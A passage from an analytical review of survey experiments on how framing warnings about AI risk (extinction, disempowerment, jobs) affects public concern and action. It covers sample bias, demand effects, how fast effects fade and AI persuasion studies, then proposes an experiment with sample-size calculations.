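Many of these studies, including all three by Hoes and Gilardi, recruited people through Prolific. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

A sample that leans liberal mainly distorts levels of concern. In YouGov's September 2026 figures, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. A sample with 70 liberals for every 30 conservatives would put concern at about 56%, compared with 52.5% for an even split. In 2023, when conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals, the same imbalance would have lowered the figure slightly. A sample that leans liberal would therefore also exaggerate the growth in concern, which may have inflated the rise in the Observatory's count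 of people who name AI as an extinction risk.

An unrepresentative panel distorts treatment effects less, because every group comes from the same panel. It biases them only if liberals or graduates respond to messages differently from other people. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans and found little difference in how the parties responded. Education may matter more. In the Observatory's first study, the articles and videos influenced people with a bachelor's degree about 3 points more than others. If that holds generally, a panel with too many graduates slightly overstates the effect on the public. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, so education is the likelier source of bias in their results.

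Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is known as an experimenter demand effect. *Demand effects in survey experiments* reports tests of five experimental designs with more than 12,000 people, and argues that online survey experiments are robust to this problem. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with it, and that researchers can estimate the bias's upper limit if doubts remain. For example, they can tell some participants that they expect the message to make people more worried. If this raises concern by only 0.1 points, unprompted guessing probably accounts for no more than that.

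When participants guess what a study is about and answer to match, warnings look more effective than they are, especially in before-and-after tests. Such guessing could also hide a small distraction effect in a controlled experiment. Few people who read headlines about extinction would guess that the researchers were testing whether the headlines made them care less about bias, but some might decide that the study was about the dangers of AI and raise all their ratings, including those for bias.

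### When one text represents a whole framing

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested two articles from *Time* magazine about the risk of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky's article raised readers' average estimate of the risk by 11 points, and the one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4 points. With 50 readers each, chance may explain some of the gap. But a researcher who used only one article to represent the extinction framing could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one it was.

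A larger sample of respondents doesn't solve this problem. Suppose extinction texts and jobs texts are equally effective on average, but the effects of individual texts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05, measured in standard deviations of people's answers. If researchers pick one text of each kind at random, the true effects of the two will typically differ by about √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07. An enormous experiment would measure that gap precisely, and researchers could wrongly attribute it to the framing. With 20 texts of each kind, the typical gap between the two averages would be 0.05 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.016.

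This weakens any claim that one framing beats another, without favouring either side. Using several texts helps less if everyone reads all of them. Hoes and Gilardi showed each group all five of its headlines, so we can't tell from their results whether one headline caused most of the effect.

Using more texts doesn't separate the effect of a harm's severity from the effects of its timing and probability, because every extinction text may describe a later and less likely harm than every jobs text. If readers discount distant or improbable harms, these comparisons understate how much severity matters to them.

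### How fast do the effects fade?

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (2017), the political scientist Alexander Coppock measured how much of a message's effect lasts on other political topics. In 18 experiments, participants answered questions right after seeing a message and again about ten days later, without seeing it a second time. On average, 44% of the original effect remained.

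Some effects lasted much longer than others, which Coppock explains with a simple model. A person's answer is a weighted sum of considerations:

answer = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is a consideration, such as "AI could take my job", and each w is the weight the person gives it. A framing message mostly increases the weight on a consideration people already know, and the weight soon drops back. New information adds a consideration that people may remember.

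Coppock sorted the experiments by how persistent this model predicted their effects would be. After ten days, the effects predicted to be weakly persistent kept 18% of their original size, the moderately persistent ones 34% and the strongly persistent ones 58%. Research findings about capital punishment kept 93% of their effect, whereas describing gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had no detectable effect by then. Effects that started larger didn't last any better.

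On this model, the effect of a sentence saying that AI could end humanity should fade quickly among people who have heard the idea before. The effect of an account of the Hugging Face break-in should last longer among people who hadn't heard of it. No published study appears to have tested either prediction.

Several other studies have followed up with participants. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one climate message with three. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had Democrats talk to a chatbot about how Republicans think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used chatbots to argue for political positions in the UK. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters.

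| Study | Message | Time since message | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | One climate message | 1 week | 32% |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | Three climate messages | 1 week | 83% |
| *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* | One or three climate messages | 8 weeks | 6–8% |
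| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | Five-minute chat with AI | 1 week | About 33% |
| Coppock | Newspaper opinion articles | 10 days | 52% |
| Coppock | Newspaper opinion articles | 30 days | 50% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Chat with AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat with AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat with a human persuader | 5–10 months | 5%, not detectable |

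Immediate results overstate how much a single warning changes concern or support for regulation in the long run. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines caused a 0.31-point rise on a ten-point scale. If that rise faded at Coppock's average rate, about 0.14 points would remain after ten days. Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect in their two-month follow-up, which is consistent with such fading.

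Any distraction caused by a single warning would probably fade too. But people outside experiments hear about AI repeatedly. Three climate messages had a longer-lasting effect than one, but were no more persuasive overall. If warnings about AI work the same way, repetition would keep concern from fading without steadily increasing it.

The effects that last give some reassurance that the results are not just demand effects. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who only said what researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to still give changed answers months later.

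### Opponents, sponsors and news

Most participants in AI message experiments read a warning but no reply to it. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but small ones in more realistic studies where framings competed. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) found that the durability of these effects also depends heavily on whether people see competing framings.

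Experiments that present a warning without a rebuttal therefore probably overstate its effect in a public debate. Rebuttals could also change which framing works best. Critics can dismiss extinction as science fiction more easily than they can deny that a particular teenager was harmed. In that case, these experiments would overstate the effect of extinction messages more than that of messages about children.

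A sponsor's stake can affect which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. This weakens the evidence both that existential risk ranks last and that extinction ties for first.

The same caution applies to campaign polling. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the Democratic group Tomorrow Together planned a $4 million advertising campaign against four Republicans in competitive House districts. The adverts criticised their votes for a 2025 bill that would have blocked state AI regulation. A poll the group commissioned found that voters in these districts trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. Curi describes this as a shift from earlier polls in which Americans were unsure which party to trust on AI. But the earlier polls were national and asked about AI in general,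 so the different question or location could explain the apparent shift.

Tomorrow Together's campaign put messages about AI in front of real voters, who were also seeing adverts on other subjects. But the election results don't show how much the adverts mattered, because many other things influenced these races. The campaign could have measured their effect by randomly choosing which neighbourhoods received the adverts and comparing votes there with votes elsewhere.

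Finally, the public has changed since researchers did much of the fieldwork in 2024 and 2025. Warnings about extinction may now be more effective because the Hugging Face break-in makes them sound more plausible, or less effective because more people have already heard them.

Existential risk ranked last in October 2025, and this is probably the result most likely to be out of date. The August 2026 focus groups suggest that a real incident made catastrophe easier to believe. But harm to children and job losses were also in the news in 2026, so existential risk may not have moved up. The evidence against distraction is dated too, since weeks of coverage of rogue AI could hold far more of people's attention than five headlines did.

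### Do changed attitudes lead to action?

Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this with petitions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and pig welfare. The one closest to AI risk opposed facial recognition.

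Participants rated their support for a petition, chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes and then rated their support again. The model tried to persuade them to sign, except in a control group, where it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants could then sign the real petition with their name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who completed every step. The persuasive chats increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

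Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the kinds of chat that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and chat type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they come from few data points. Their 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is possible. They also compare kinds of chat, not people, so they don't show that someone's attitude is unrelated to whether they sign.

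Chats that gave facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes, but in the second experiment they were the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign the petition. They increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for chats in which the AI could combine all the techniques. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

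A test that measures only attitudes may therefore favour a message that persuades doubters but does little to mobilise supporters. For example, an extinction message could raise concern the most while a jobs message collects more signatures from people already worried about work, or the reverse could happen.

Written warnings may have much less effect on behaviour than these chats did. A chatbot can answer objections, help someone plan when to act, or ask for a small commitment before a larger one, and a leaflet can do little of this. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour. In the climate study by Voelkel and colleagues, six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

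The petition experiments were also easier than real campaigning in some ways, because participants were paid to take part and signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a town hall meeting. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique, since all eight strategies increased signing by fairly similar amounts.

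A fading effect matters less for a petition than for an election. A signature still counts if the signer loses interest the next day, but a message in June affects a vote in November only if some of its influence lasts. In the separate study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI chat increased donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, the chat had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

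### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared extinction, disempowerment and present-harm framings with a control group and measured a real action. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning people to four groups and giving half of each message group a different date:

| Group | Near version | Distant version |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could kill everyone within 5 years | AI could kill everyone within 30 years |
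| Disempowerment | Humans could permanently lose control of AI within 5 years | Humans could permanently lose control of AI within 30 years |
| Present harm | AI could replace millions of workers within 5 years | AI could replace millions of workers within 30 years |
| Control | An article on an unrelated subject | The same kind of article |

Job losses 30 years away aren't really a present harm, but including them would show whether the effect of warnings about jobs depends on the losses being near. Researchers should also ask participants how likely they think the harm is, because a nearer catastrophe may seem less believable.

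Each framing needs many texts, perhaps 20. Campaigners who favour that framing could write them, so that nobody could blame a poor result on weak examples. The texts should be about the same length. They should also make a similar number of factual claims, because in the study of expert persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. All the claims should be true, so that researchers don't have to correct any before the follow-up.

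Half the people in each message group could also read a critic's reply. Everyone would then rate their concern about all three dangers on the same scale and see two real petitions, one about catastrophic risk and one about a present harm. They could sign either, both or neither. If people who read about extinction signed the present-harm petition less often than the control group, that would be evidence that the extinction message distracts people from acting on present harms.

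Four weeks later, participants would answer the same questions and get a new chance to act, such as by donating. Researchers should balance the sample by party and education, and publish their planned analyses in advance. Ideally, supporters and critics of the distraction hypothesis would agree on those analyses.

### How many people would it need?

The answer depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding a true effect of size d at the usual 0.05 threshold, d must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Therefore:

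n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The last column of the table translates these effects into petition signatures, assuming that 20% of the control group signs.

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group | Total for four groups | Change in signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 390 | About 1,570 | 8 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 | 4 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 25,120 | 2 percentage points |

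An effect of 0.1 is a reasonable target for comparing a warning with no warning, but differences between framings are likely to be smaller. If extinction texts raised concern by 0.10 and jobs texts by 0.15, an experiment would need about 25,000 people to detect the 0.05 gap, nearly twice as many as in the climate megastudy. Paying each person for ten minutes at about £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid in the petition experiments, would cost about £50,000 before platform fees.

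Splitting the groups by date doesn't increase the number of people needed to compare framings, because each framing's average uses both halves. But testing whether the date matters more for extinction than for jobs would take four times as many people per group to detect an effect of the same size.

The follow-up would need an even larger sample. If 44% of an effect of 0.1 remained, detecting that 0.044 effect would take about 8,100 people per group. In the study of expert persuaders, 2,782 of 4,055 people (69%) returned after five to ten months. At that rate, the experiment would have to start with about 47,000 people across the four groups. Detecting what remained of a 0.05 gap between two framings would require starting with about 190,000.

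Studies could use smaller samples if they asked people about their concern a week before showing them any text. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones would remove 49% of the variance and roughly halve the required sample. Asking in a separate survey would also make the study's purpose less obvious. The reduction in sample size would probably be smaller for petitions, because earlier concern predicts less reliably who signs.

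The formula also ignores differences between texts. If the texts' effects varied as much as in the earlier example, using 20 texts per framing would add an error of about 0.016 to a comparison of two framings, close to the sampling error of 0.018 with 6,280 people per group. With groups that large, writing more texts could reduce the total error as much as recruiting thousands more people.
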